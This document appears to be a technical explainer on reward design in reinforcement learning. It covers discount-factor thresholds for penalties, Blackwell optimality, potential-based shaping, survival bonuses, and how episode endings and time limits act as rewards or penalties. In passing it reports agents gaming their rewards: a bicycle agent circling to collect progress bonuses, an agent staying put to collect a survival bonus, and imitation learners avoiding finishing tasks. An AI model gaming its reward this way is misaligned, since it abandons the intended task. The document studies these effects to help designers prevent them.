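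The gap also determines how accurate a learned estimate has to be. According to *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026), errors of up to Λ in the scores can change the chosen action only where the gap is at most 2Λ, because at worst the best action's score is too low by Λ and its rival's is too high by Λ. The gap is small just above a switching point. At P = 3 the detour is ahead by 0.39, so errors of 0.2 can put the agent back on the short path. At P = 10 it is ahead by 7.04, so the errors would have to reach 3.52 to do the same.

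Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Abstaining gives no reward, while eating gives a reward of 1 but half the time moves the agent permanently to a bad state. If arriving there carries a one-off penalty D, eating once and then abstaining is worth 1 − γD/2, so abstaining becomes the better choice when D exceeds 2/γ. In their version D is slightly above this threshold, at 2(1+ε)/γ, so always abstaining is better than eating once by only ε. An agent that overestimates the value of eating by a little more than ε will eat every time, and that policy is worth −ε/(1−γ/2), or nearly −2ε when γ is close to 1. The loss is larger than the gap of ε because the gap measures only the loss from eating once.

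Their remedy changes the learning update and keeps the penalty the same. When an action leads back to the same state, the new update computes its target as if the agent will repeat that action. In the cake problem, this widens the gap to ε/(1−γ/2) without changing the best choice. They also tested the update on a simulated bicycle with a hundred decisions per second, where each decision contributes little to success. The new update needed fewer iterations than the ordinary one to produce policies that balanced and reached a goal 1 km away. The ordinary update's early policies circled the goal forever.

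*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy is optimal exactly when no change of action in a single state improves it. With 20 states and 4 actions in each, checking a policy therefore takes 60 comparisons instead of about a trillion. A designer who knows the whole MDP can find the next switching point by calculating where each of these 60 changes starts to improve the policy, comparing the old and new policies in the state where they differ.

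### The same penalty at different discount factors

Now hold the penalty fixed and vary γ. Suppose an action earns a gain g at once and triggers a penalty P after k steps, and refusing is worth 0. The agent refuses if γᵏP is larger than g, that is, if

γ > (g/P)^(1/k).

The table lists the discount factor γ above which an optimal agent refuses a gain of 1 to avoid a later penalty. For a penalty of 10 after 50 steps, this threshold is γ = 0.955.

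| Delay of the penalty (steps) | P = 10 | P = 100 | P = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.631 | 0.501 |
| 50 | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.871 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.933 |
| 500 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

At a delay of 500 steps, even a penalty of 1,000 deters only an agent with a γ above 0.986.

A higher γ doesn't always favour caution. In the problem with the short path and the detour, the switching penalty, above which the detour is best, is 10(γ³ − γ¹⁰). It is 1.24 at γ = 0.5, peaks at 4.18 near γ = 0.84 and falls to 0.07 at γ = 0.999. With a penalty of 1, the short path is best between γ = 0.465 and γ = 0.984, and the detour is best below and above that range. At a very low γ, the goal is worth so little that the penalty on the second step outweighs it.

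*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an even shorter example. An agent can take 1 now, or 6 on the next step followed by −8 on the step after. The second option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below that range, the 6 is discounted too heavily to beat taking 1 now, and above it, the −8 cancels too much of the 6. The paper also proves that there is no limit on how many times the best policy can switch as γ changes, even in a problem with only two policies.

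When the gain recurs, a higher γ can stop a penalty from changing which policy is best. If an agent can incur a one-time penalty P at the start to earn an extra g on every step forever, the extra reward has a discounted total of g/(1−γ). Avoiding the penalty is better only if γ is below 1 − g/P. With g = 0.1 and P = 10, the best policy avoids the penalty at γ = 0.98 and incurs it at γ = 0.995.

### Blackwell optimality

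In any finite problem, this switching stops before γ reaches 1, and a policy that is best from there on is called Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik set out the proof. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation is a set of linear equations whose solution gives each state's value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies and states, there is some γ below 1 after which none of these values cross and the order of the policies in each state stays fixed.

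With a penalty of 1, the best policy changes for the last time at γ = 0.984, above which the detour beats the short path. Without a penalty, the short path is best at every γ below 1, although both paths have an undiscounted total of 10. Any positive penalty makes the detour Blackwell optimal, but with a smaller penalty, γ must be closer to 1 before the detour is best. For a penalty of 0.1, the threshold is about 0.9986. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when every run has a limited length, a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) treats an agent as short-sighted if its γ is too low to single out a Blackwell-optimal policy, even if the agent solves its discounted problem perfectly.

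A Blackwell-optimal policy isn't necessarily cautious. In the recurring-gain example, it accepts the penalty however large P is. An agent that maximises its average reward per step would ignore the penalty, because a single penalty doesn't affect the average over an endless run.

Grand-Clément and Petrik make "close enough to 1" precise with the Blackwell discount factor, the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. They add a third option to their example, paying 8/3 on the next step and −16/9 on the one after. It is worth exactly 1 at γ = 3/4 and less at every other γ. Taking 1 now is optimal at every γ from 1/2 up, but an agent that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may pick the third option, which isn't Blackwell optimal. The Blackwell discount factor in this example is therefore 3/4.

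For larger problems, the threshold for γ is hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on it from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities. For the two-path problem with a penalty of 1, which has 17 states, their bound is about 1 − 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, while the true threshold is 0.984. Allamigeon and colleagues tighten such bounds, but they also construct problems in which γ must be extremely close to 1. In one of these, restated in terms of rewards, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or take a penalty of 3 for a one-in-ten chance to advance. Four more advances, each with the same chance, lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Taking the penalty is optimal only when γ is above 0.9999967, an effective horizon of 300,000 steps. The problem has six states, and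 each additional state multiplies the horizon by ten.

These results assume that the rewards do not depend on γ. Yin and colleagues describe a three-state problem in which the best discounted policy loops forever however close γ is to 1, even though its undiscounted total reward is minus infinity. But one of the rewards is γ itself, so changing γ changes the problem. If that reward is fixed at 0.9, the loop is optimal only up to γ = 0.966, and above that the best policy goes to the exit. For a finite collection of problems, the largest of their Blackwell discount factors works for all of them. An infinite collection may have no γ that works for every problem, as the two-path problem with ever smaller penalties shows.

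Setting γ as high as possible isn't always safe. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a γ too close to 1 can fail to single out the Blackwell-optimal policy because computers have limited precision. For example, an agent that earns 1 on every step has a value of 100 million at γ = 0.99999999. If a program stores that value to seven significant digits, subtracting a one-off penalty of 1 doesn't change it.

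When values are approximate, a high γ can start to hurt performance much sooner. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer trained agents to play Tetris with approximate values. The natural γ for Tetris is 1, since a line counts the same whenever the player clears it. Yet agents trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 cleared a little over 20,000 lines per game, against about 4,000 with γ = 1. Petrik and Scherrer attribute this to rewards coming only every few moves while approximation errors arise on every move, so a lower γ removes more error than useful reward. A γ this low would also make a distant penalty almost useless as a deterrent. At γ = 0.88, a penalty 50 steps away keeps less than 0.2% of its weight.

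## Why can potential-based shaping be any size without changing the best policy?

A penalty changes the best policy once it passes a switching point. Potential-based shaping has no switching point. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on each step from s to the next state s′. Multiplying all the potentials by a million makes every extra reward a million times larger, but the best policy stays the same.

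### What the theorem claims

Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates both halves of their theorem, sufficiency and necessity, for discounted problems. According to the sufficiency half, adding an F of this form to any MDP leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged, so the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the original rewards.

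Any other extra reward that depends on s, the action and s′ changes the optimal policies for some transition probabilities and original rewards, which is the necessity half of the result. It may not change them in a particular problem. A penalty of 20 for a fall is not potential-based, for example, but the delivery robot's best policy still used the ledge. A designer who knows nothing about the problem has no guarantee that the optimal policies will stay the same unless the extra reward is potential-based.

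Designers usually know something about the environment. In a grid of rooms, for example, they may not know where the walls are, but they know that the robot can't jump from one end of the building to the other. The 1999 proof of necessity doesn't cover this case, because it allows a move from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues prove that potentials are still the only safe choice if, whenever a state has two possible successors, two different actions might lead to them. Ruling out long jumps therefore doesn't make any other kind of extra reward safe.

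### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it. After T steps, everything has cancelled except

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the run continues, and the sum approaches −Φ(s₀). This limit depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

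Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s). It also lowers every action value in that state by Φ(s), so the best action stays best and the action gap stays the same size. On a graph of value against the scale of the potential, the lines for all policies are parallel, so they never cross.

The potentials have to be bounded for this to work, as they always are when there are finitely many states. Suppose an endless corridor has cells 0, 1, 2 and so on, and cell n has potential γ⁻ⁿ. An agent that walks forward forever receives a shaping reward of 0 on every step. An agent that stays in cell 0 receives −(1−γ) on every step, for a discounted total of −1. Shaping therefore makes walking worth 1 more than staying, because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it.

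### A penalty with a refund

Suppose a region has a potential of −10, all other states have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Entering the region gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) − 0 = −9.9, which looks like a penalty. But each further step inside gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and leaving gives one of 10. The table counts all rewards from the moment of entry.

| What the agent does | Entering | Discounted rewards for staying | Discounted reward for leaving | Total | Total with a plain penalty of 9.9 |
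|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves on the next step | −9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 0 | −9.9 |
| Stays 50 steps, then leaves | −9.9 | 3.91 | 5.99 | 0 | −9.9 |
| Never leaves | −9.9 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | −9.9 |

A plain penalty of the same size changes the best policy only because the agent never gets it back. In the earlier choice between a short path and a detour at γ = 0.95, a plain penalty of 2.59 at the hazard was enough to make the detour best. If the hazard had a potential of −1,000 instead, the agent would lose 950 on entering and gain 1,000 on the next step. Discounted to the time of entry, the gain is also 950, so the short path would still be worth 8.15 and the detour 5.69.

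Potential-based shaping rewards also cancel when the designer uses them to encourage progress. Bahrpeyma recounts a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent received rewards for riding a bicycle towards a goal and learned to circle repeatedly, collecting the bonus on each lap. With a potential, the agent loses as much by riding away as it gained by riding closer, after discounting. Some steps of a lap may still have a positive shaping reward, but repeated circling cannot raise the return.

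### When part of the reward is not refunded

The proof holds only if the last potential term vanishes. If a run ends in a state with non-zero potential, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return and can change the best policy, just as an ordinary reward can.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals that both end the run. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for reaching the first goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. The agent therefore prefers the first goal, which is worse, whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

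Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 fixes this. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but the agent then keeps the potential of the state before the goal, which only moves the problem back one step.

A designer might try to discourage failure by giving a failure state a potential of −1,000. If failure ends the run and the program leaves that potential in place, the final step carries a penalty of 990 at γ = 0.99, and no later step cancels it. The potential then works as an ordinary one-off penalty, and the theorem no longer applies. If the program correctly sets the terminal potential to 0, the shaping no longer deters failure.

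Time limits cause the same problem. If a run is stopped after 100 steps while the agent is in the region with a potential of −10, the agent is left with 0.99¹⁰⁰ × (−10) = −3.66. Grześ recommends treating the last state of such a run as terminal and setting its potential to 0, even if the same state has its normal potential in runs that continue past it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the normal potential at their limit of 324 steps, which at γ = 0.99 leaves at most 4% of the largest potential. An agent can also avoid the leftover by bootstrapping from the last state at the time limit. The correct shaped estimate for that state is lower than the unshaped one by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover potential.

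The discount factor in the shaping reward must also match the agent's. If the designer uses βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts by γ, the agent receives the correct shaping reward plus an extra (β−γ)Φ(s′) on every step. Grześ points out that leaving out the discount and using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is not safe in general. In the example region, the agent would then receive −10 for entering, 0 for staying and +10 for leaving. With γ = 0.99, an agent that leaves at once loses 0.1, but one that stays forever loses 10. The mismatch adds a penalty of 0.1 per step inside the region.

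### Adding a constant to every potential

Adding a constant c to the potential of every nonterminal state also leaves the best policy unchanged, though it changes the agent's rewards. On an ordinary step, the shaping reward changes by γc − c = −c(1−γ). On a step into a terminal state, it changes by −c, because the terminal potential stays at 0. The discounted sum of these changes is −c in every run, regardless of when or whether the run ends.

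In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) add a chosen amount b to every reward except the last by adding a constant c = b/(γ−1) to the potential. For example, adding 1 to each of these rewards at γ = 0.99 takes a constant of −100, which also adds 100 to the final reward. That final addition keeps the best policy the same. Without it, the extra 1 per step would be a survival bonus, which can make an agent prolong its runs.

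### How scale and offset affect learning

The size of a potential doesn't change the best policy, but it may affect how an agent learns. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora about Q-learning with a separate estimate for each state and action. Suppose one agent learns from shaped rewards with initial estimates of 0, while another learns from the original rewards but starts with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in state s. After the same experience, their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). If both usually take the action with the highest estimate and otherwise act at random, they behave identically. Choosing a potential is therefore equivalent to choosing the agent's initial estimates. This equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

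A badly chosen potential does more harm if it is large. If each update corrects a tenth of the error in an estimate, an initial error of 10 takes 22 updates to fall below 1, and an initial error of 1,000 takes 66, even if the targets are already correct.

Müller and Kudenko derive a limit on the useful scale of the potentials. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, all other steps give 0 and the initial estimates are 0. Since terminal states have a potential of 0, stepping into the goal from s gives a shaped reward of 1 − Φ(s). If Φ(s) is 5, the reward is −4, so the agent's first success lowers its estimate of the action that reached the goal. If Φ(s) is negative, stepping into any other terminal state gives a positive reward, which encourages the agent to end the run without reaching the goal. The potentials next to terminal states should therefore lie between 0 and 1.

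Müller and Kudenko tested different offsets, but not different scales. They found that even a perfect potential, equal to the optimal value of each state, needed suitable initial estimates. On a 25-by-25 grid, an agent with this potential learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

The main grid experiment used a γ of 0.95 and a potential that reflected the true distance to the goal. It tested initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with several offsets, and averaged the results of five training runs of 250,000 steps. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent found the optimal policy only if the offset cancelled the mismatch between the ordinary rewards and the initial estimates. For initial estimates of 1, this required adding 0.05 to each ordinary reward, or adding a constant of −1 to the potential.

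When every step instead gave a reward of −1, cancelling that penalty took a constant of about −20 in the potential. Some agents then learned very quickly and others did not learn at all. The program cut off runs after 250 steps and set the last state's potential to 0, so an agent also gained about 20 from the constant when its run was cut off. Some agents kept returning to the state where an earlier run had been cut off.

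Müller and Kudenko also tested offsets with neural networks at γ = 0.99, using ten training runs for each setting:

- In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright. Shaping sped up learning when b was 0 or negative, but agents with a positive b performed close to zero. A b of 1 would add 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls.
- In Mountain Car, the agent pays 1 per step until it gets a car up a hill. Only a b of 0 or 1 led to policies that reliably solved the task. The best was 1, which exactly cancels the cost of a step.

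The offset clearly matters, then, but the best choice depends on how runs end as well as on the ordinary rewards.

### Shaping for an agent that can't see the whole map

Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single opening in either a wall or a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, with more for getting there sooner. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 square of cells. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did ten training runs of three million steps each for every combination of task, view and reward, for a total of 160 runs.

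The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it was −1 at the start of every run. One version used the straight-line distance and the other used the shortest path around obstacles. The table shows the average success rate over all of training.

| Obstacle | View | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
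| Lava | 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall | 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall | 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat both alternatives with either view. Most of the unshaped agent's failures came from not finding the opening, and this potential leads the agent straight to it. In the wall task, the unshaped agent already did well and had little to gain. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning, and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned.

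Shaping also led to more deaths early in training. With the larger view, 22.5% of runs in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava without shaping, compared with 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. All the potentials were negative except at lava, where the potential was 0, so stepping into lava gave a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, that reward was about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best step forward gave 0.12. Dying is never optimal, because a run that ends in lava has the same discounted shaping total as one that reaches the goal, but an agent has to learn that from experience.

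For comparison, Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. An agent could move back and forth between two cells and collect a discounted total of about 2, which is more than the task's own reward. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned either task.

The three failed runs in the wall task might have had a similar cause. With a negative potential, the agent gets a small shaping reward for every step it stands still, up to 0.01 at the starting distance. In the failed runs, running out of time gave an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, and average success was 0.61 instead of 0.65,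 a difference well within the noise. So the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation.

This result doesn't contradict the Mountain Car experiment, because the offsets were very different sizes. Adding 1 to the potential changes an ordinary reward by 0.01 at γ = 0.99, while Müller and Kudenko's best setting changed it by 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the scale of the shaping rewards might explain the failures, since their software also rescaled all rewards during training. However, they did not vary the scale.

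### Shaping that depends on the action

Cancelling bonuses late can also cause problems. Some methods give an agent bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states, then subtract them all at the end of the run. Because of discounting, the final deduction has to grow with the length of the run. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a deduction of about 23,000 on the thousandth. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and the agent never scored.

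Their method doesn't require the bonuses to cancel out fully. Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy by lowering all action values in a state by the same amount, but this is stricter than necessary, because bonuses can favour some actions over others as long as the best actions stay best. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the game's rewards and the bonuses. If a bonus would make an action look good when it is worse than the current policy by the game's rewards, the method reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this. If an action is at least as good as the current policy by the game's rewards but the bonuses make it look worse, the method raises its bonus.

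The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that the agent doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it. But the estimates are poor early in training, so one version phases in the corrections. Over 20 runs, this version scored higher than the uncorrected exploration bonus, while the earlier methods designed to preserve the best policy did not.

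## How does the end of an episode act as a reward or a penalty?

Potential-based shaping needs care at the end of an episode (one run from start to finish) because no later step can cancel the leftover potential. Ordinary rewards raise a similar problem. After an episode ends, the agent receives nothing more, which affects the return in the same way as a reward of 0 on every later step. Ending the episode therefore acts as a penalty if the agent would otherwise have earned positive rewards, and as a reward if it would have received negative ones, even if the designer attached no reward or penalty to the ending itself.

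*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that death can act as a penalty or a reward for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions. A policy's value is then the same as if death were an inescapable state with a reward of 0 on every step. If no reward is negative and some action has a positive value, the optimal agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

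Shifting the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 can therefore make an agent that avoided death seek it instead. In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change the agent's behavior. When death ends the episode, the designer would have to keep subtracting 1 after death, or apply a one-off penalty of 1/(1−γ) at the moment of death, to keep the behavior the same.

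### Survival bonuses

Designers of walking robots often add a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends. *HuMBLE* (2026), which covers robots that learn to move from human motion, uses this bonus to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

Suppose the bonus is b and the episode ends at step T, so the agent receives b on steps 0 to T−1. By the formula for a geometric series, the discounted total is

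b(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) = b/(1−γ) − γᵀ × b/(1−γ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is the discounted value of a one-off penalty of b/(1−γ) at step T. A survival bonus is therefore a constant plus an implicit penalty for ending the episode. The identity holds for every run, so it also holds on average when T is random.

At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step creates a hidden penalty of 100 for ending the episode. At γ = 0.999, the hidden penalty rises to 1,000, whereas an explicit penalty for falling would stay the same size. If the agent also receives the bonus on the step that ends the episode, the hidden penalty for a bonus of b is γb/(1−γ), which gives 99 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99.

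*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a probability. Under the stopping interpretation of discounting, adding b to every reward raises the normalised value by b times the probability that the agent is still alive when the process stops. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds 0.63 if the agent always dies at step 100, and 1 if it never dies.

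If the bonus for staying alive is too large, survival can become more attractive than the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an undiscounted agent that learned to stay in place and collect this bonus.

The hidden penalty also applies when an episode ends in success. Suppose an agent can finish its task now for a reward of 10 or keep collecting a survival bonus of b per step. At γ = 0.99, collecting the bonus forever is worth 100b, so the agent never finishes if b is above 0.1. Finishing later is worth a weighted average of these two options, so it is never worth more than the better one.

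*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents learning from expert demonstrations avoided completing the task when all rewards were positive, and ended the episode early when all rewards were negative. In the simpler tasks, agents with a constant negative reward learned to finish without any information from the demonstrations, because finishing stopped the penalties.

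### The cost of a fall in SafeExplorer

The reward on the final step can be a poor measure of an agent's incentive to avoid falling. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, trained three simulated robots with γ = 0.99 and at most 1,000 steps per episode. The last column of the table estimates the later reward a trained robot loses by falling, assuming it earns its average return evenly over 1,000 steps and the time limit is only a feature of training.

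| Robot | Reward on the falling step | Average return late in training | Approximate value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Includes a penalty of 1 | 3,855 | 386 |
| Ant | Bonus of 1, minus movement and contact costs | 2,698 | 270 |
| Go1 | 0 | 5,509 | 551 |

For the HalfCheetah, the explicit penalty is about 0.3% of the lost value. The Ant still receives its usual bonus for being healthy on the step when it falls, but it loses all later rewards.

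The strength of this deterrent depends on how much reward the agent expects to earn. An agent that expects only 0.01 per step loses about 1 in value when it falls, so an explicit penalty of 1 would double the loss. An agent that expects negative reward on every step would benefit from falling without an explicit penalty.

Daneshmand and colleagues reduce falls mainly by using a second controller, which takes over when the robot leaves a safe region. While this controller is active, the learning agent receives a reward of 0 per step. If the recovery succeeds after k steps, it is worth γᵏ times the value of the state where the agent resumes control. If it fails, it is worth only the discounted reward of the final step. The Ant's recoveries last 159 steps on average, so the discount weight is 0.20. If the state where the agent resumes control has a value of 270, a successful recovery of that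 length is worth about 55, while a failed one is worth at most 1.

### When living is costly

Designers also give agents a negative reward at each step to make them finish sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.1 per step adds up to a discounted total of −10 if the episode never ends, which is the value floor for that reward. Suppose the agent has no goal to reach but can end the episode at any step by failing, which carries only a one-off penalty P. Failing immediately then maximizes its return unless P exceeds 10.

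Waiting before failing doesn't help. If the agent fails after n steps, its total discounted cost is

0.1(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ) + γⁿP = 10(1−γⁿ) + γⁿP.

The total discounted penalty is a weighted average of P, the penalty for failing, and 10, the total for never failing. If P is 8, the total is 8 for failing at once, 9.27 for failing after 100 steps and 10 for never failing, so failing at once is best. If P is 12, never failing is best.

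A reachable goal lowers the penalty needed to keep the agent from preferring failure. Suppose reaching the goal takes 50 steps, each costing 0.1, and earns a reward of 1 on the last step. The discounted costs total 3.95 and the discounted reward is 0.61, so going to the goal has a value of −3.34. The agent prefers immediate failure unless the penalty is more than 3.34. Alternatively, raising the goal reward above 6.46 would make going to the goal better than failing even without a penalty.

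### Episodes with a fixed length

If a task really does end after H steps, failing at step T costs the agent only the rewards of the remaining H−T steps. The survival bonus then has a discounted total of

b(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) = b(1−γᴴ)/(1−γ) − γᵀ × b(1−γᴴ⁻ᵀ)/(1−γ).

The first term on the right is again the same for every policy. The hidden penalty at step T is now b(1−γᴴ⁻ᵀ)/(1−γ), which shrinks as T approaches H. Without discounting, it is b times the number of steps left. Replacing b with the size of a per-step penalty gives the failure penalty needed to stop an agent from failing just to avoid the remaining per-step penalties.

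| Steps left | Hidden penalty from a bonus of 1, γ = 0.99 | Hidden penalty from a bonus of 1, no discounting | Penalty needed to outweigh a cost of 0.1 per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9.56 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 6.34 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 | 9.93 |

Near the end of an episode, the agent has little future reward left to lose, so taking risks can be optimal. In an example by Pardo and colleagues, an agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0, or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives −1. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time. When the agent could observe the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, in a "photo finish" that would have led to a fall had the run continued.

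An agent can learn such a policy only if it can observe how much time is left. Otherwise, the same observation is sometimes followed by hundreds of rewards and sometimes by none, and the agent learns an average of the two. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend including the remaining time in the agent's observations when the limit is part of the task.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit penalty that shrinks in the same way. Their agent recommends insulin doses and meals to a simulated diabetes patient every five minutes, and each training episode lasts a day, or 288 steps. The episode ends early if blood glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 600. The agent then receives a penalty of 2 for each remaining step, or 288 in total if the episode ends halfway through the day. This penalty is meant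 to make ending early worse than continuing.

The agent also receives a survival bonus of 0.1 or 0.2 per step, but only when glucose is in a safe range and the agent recommends nothing. The explicit penalty is therefore at least ten times the undiscounted bonuses the agent could lose. The penalty also has to outweigh the negative rewards from continuing. Doing nothing while glucose is above 180 mg/dL lowers the reward by 0.005 per step for each mg/dL of excess, or by 1.6 per step at 500 mg/dL. This reduction reaches 2 per step only at 580 mg/dL, close to the point where the episode ends anyway.

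Discounting makes the explicit penalty larger relative to the per-step penalties, because the agent receives it all at once. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 2 on each of 288 steps has a discounted total of 189, compared with 576 if the full amount is applied immediately. With an hour (12 steps) left, the totals are 23 and 24.

This penalty's weakness is that it shrinks as the simulated day nears its end. The penalty for critically low glucose is in the hundreds early in the day but only 2 when one step remains, although the danger to a real patient would be the same. A separate penalty for dangerous glucose levels still gives the agent a reason to avoid them late in the day.

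### Time limits that are not part of the task

Many training programs stop an episode after a fixed number of steps just so that the agent experiences a variety of starting states. The task would have continued, so the value estimates should include the rewards the agent would have received after the cutoff.

When an episode really ends, the usual learning target, r + γV(s′), becomes just r, because the agent can earn nothing more. If the program treats a time limit as a real ending, it drops γV(s′) there too. It then gives the state where time ran out the same zero value as a fatal state. That value is too low if future rewards would be positive and too high if they would be negative.

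Suppose an agent would earn 1 on every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the true value is 100. If the program stops each episode after 200 steps and treats this as a real ending, each step appears to have a 1-in-200 chance of ending the episode to an agent that can't observe the time. Its estimate settles at 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9, which reduces the estimated loss from dying by a third. With a reward of −0.1 per step, the estimate is −6.69 instead of −10, so the agent underestimates the penalty for staying alive.

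The fix is to keep the second term, γV(s′), when time runs out, and drop it only at a real ending. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps. The resulting policy could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

The paper also compared the methods in a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated the limit as a real ending but couldn't observe the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. An agent that could observe the time stayed still in those cases. An agent that kept the second term learned to go for the more valuable goal, which is the right policy if the time limit is not part of the task.

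Daneshmand and colleagues make the same distinction when they count accidents. They don't count a robot as fallen if it is still upright when time runs out. If the end of data collection cuts a recovery short, they count it as a tentative success and estimate the value of what would have followed.

### Using termination as a constraint

Ending an episode can act as a penalty, so designers can use it to enforce limits on an agent's behaviour. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, do this with a simulated four-legged robot that carries an arm and walks under lunar gravity. When the robot breaks a limit, it has a probability δ of receiving no reward from that step onwards. The program applies this by multiplying the current reward, and the weight of all later rewards, by 1−δ, so it doesn't have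 to stop the simulation at random.

For hard limits, δ is 1, so the robot loses all further reward if it tips more than 90 degrees, strikes the ground too hard with a foot or touches anything with any body part other than its feet. Soft limits cover joint speeds, torques, slipping and a walking speed of 0.25 metres per second. For these, δ grows with the size of the violation, up to a cap that rises from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training. The gradual rise is meant to keep the robot from becoming too cautious early on. If the robot breaks several limits at once, only the largest δ counts.

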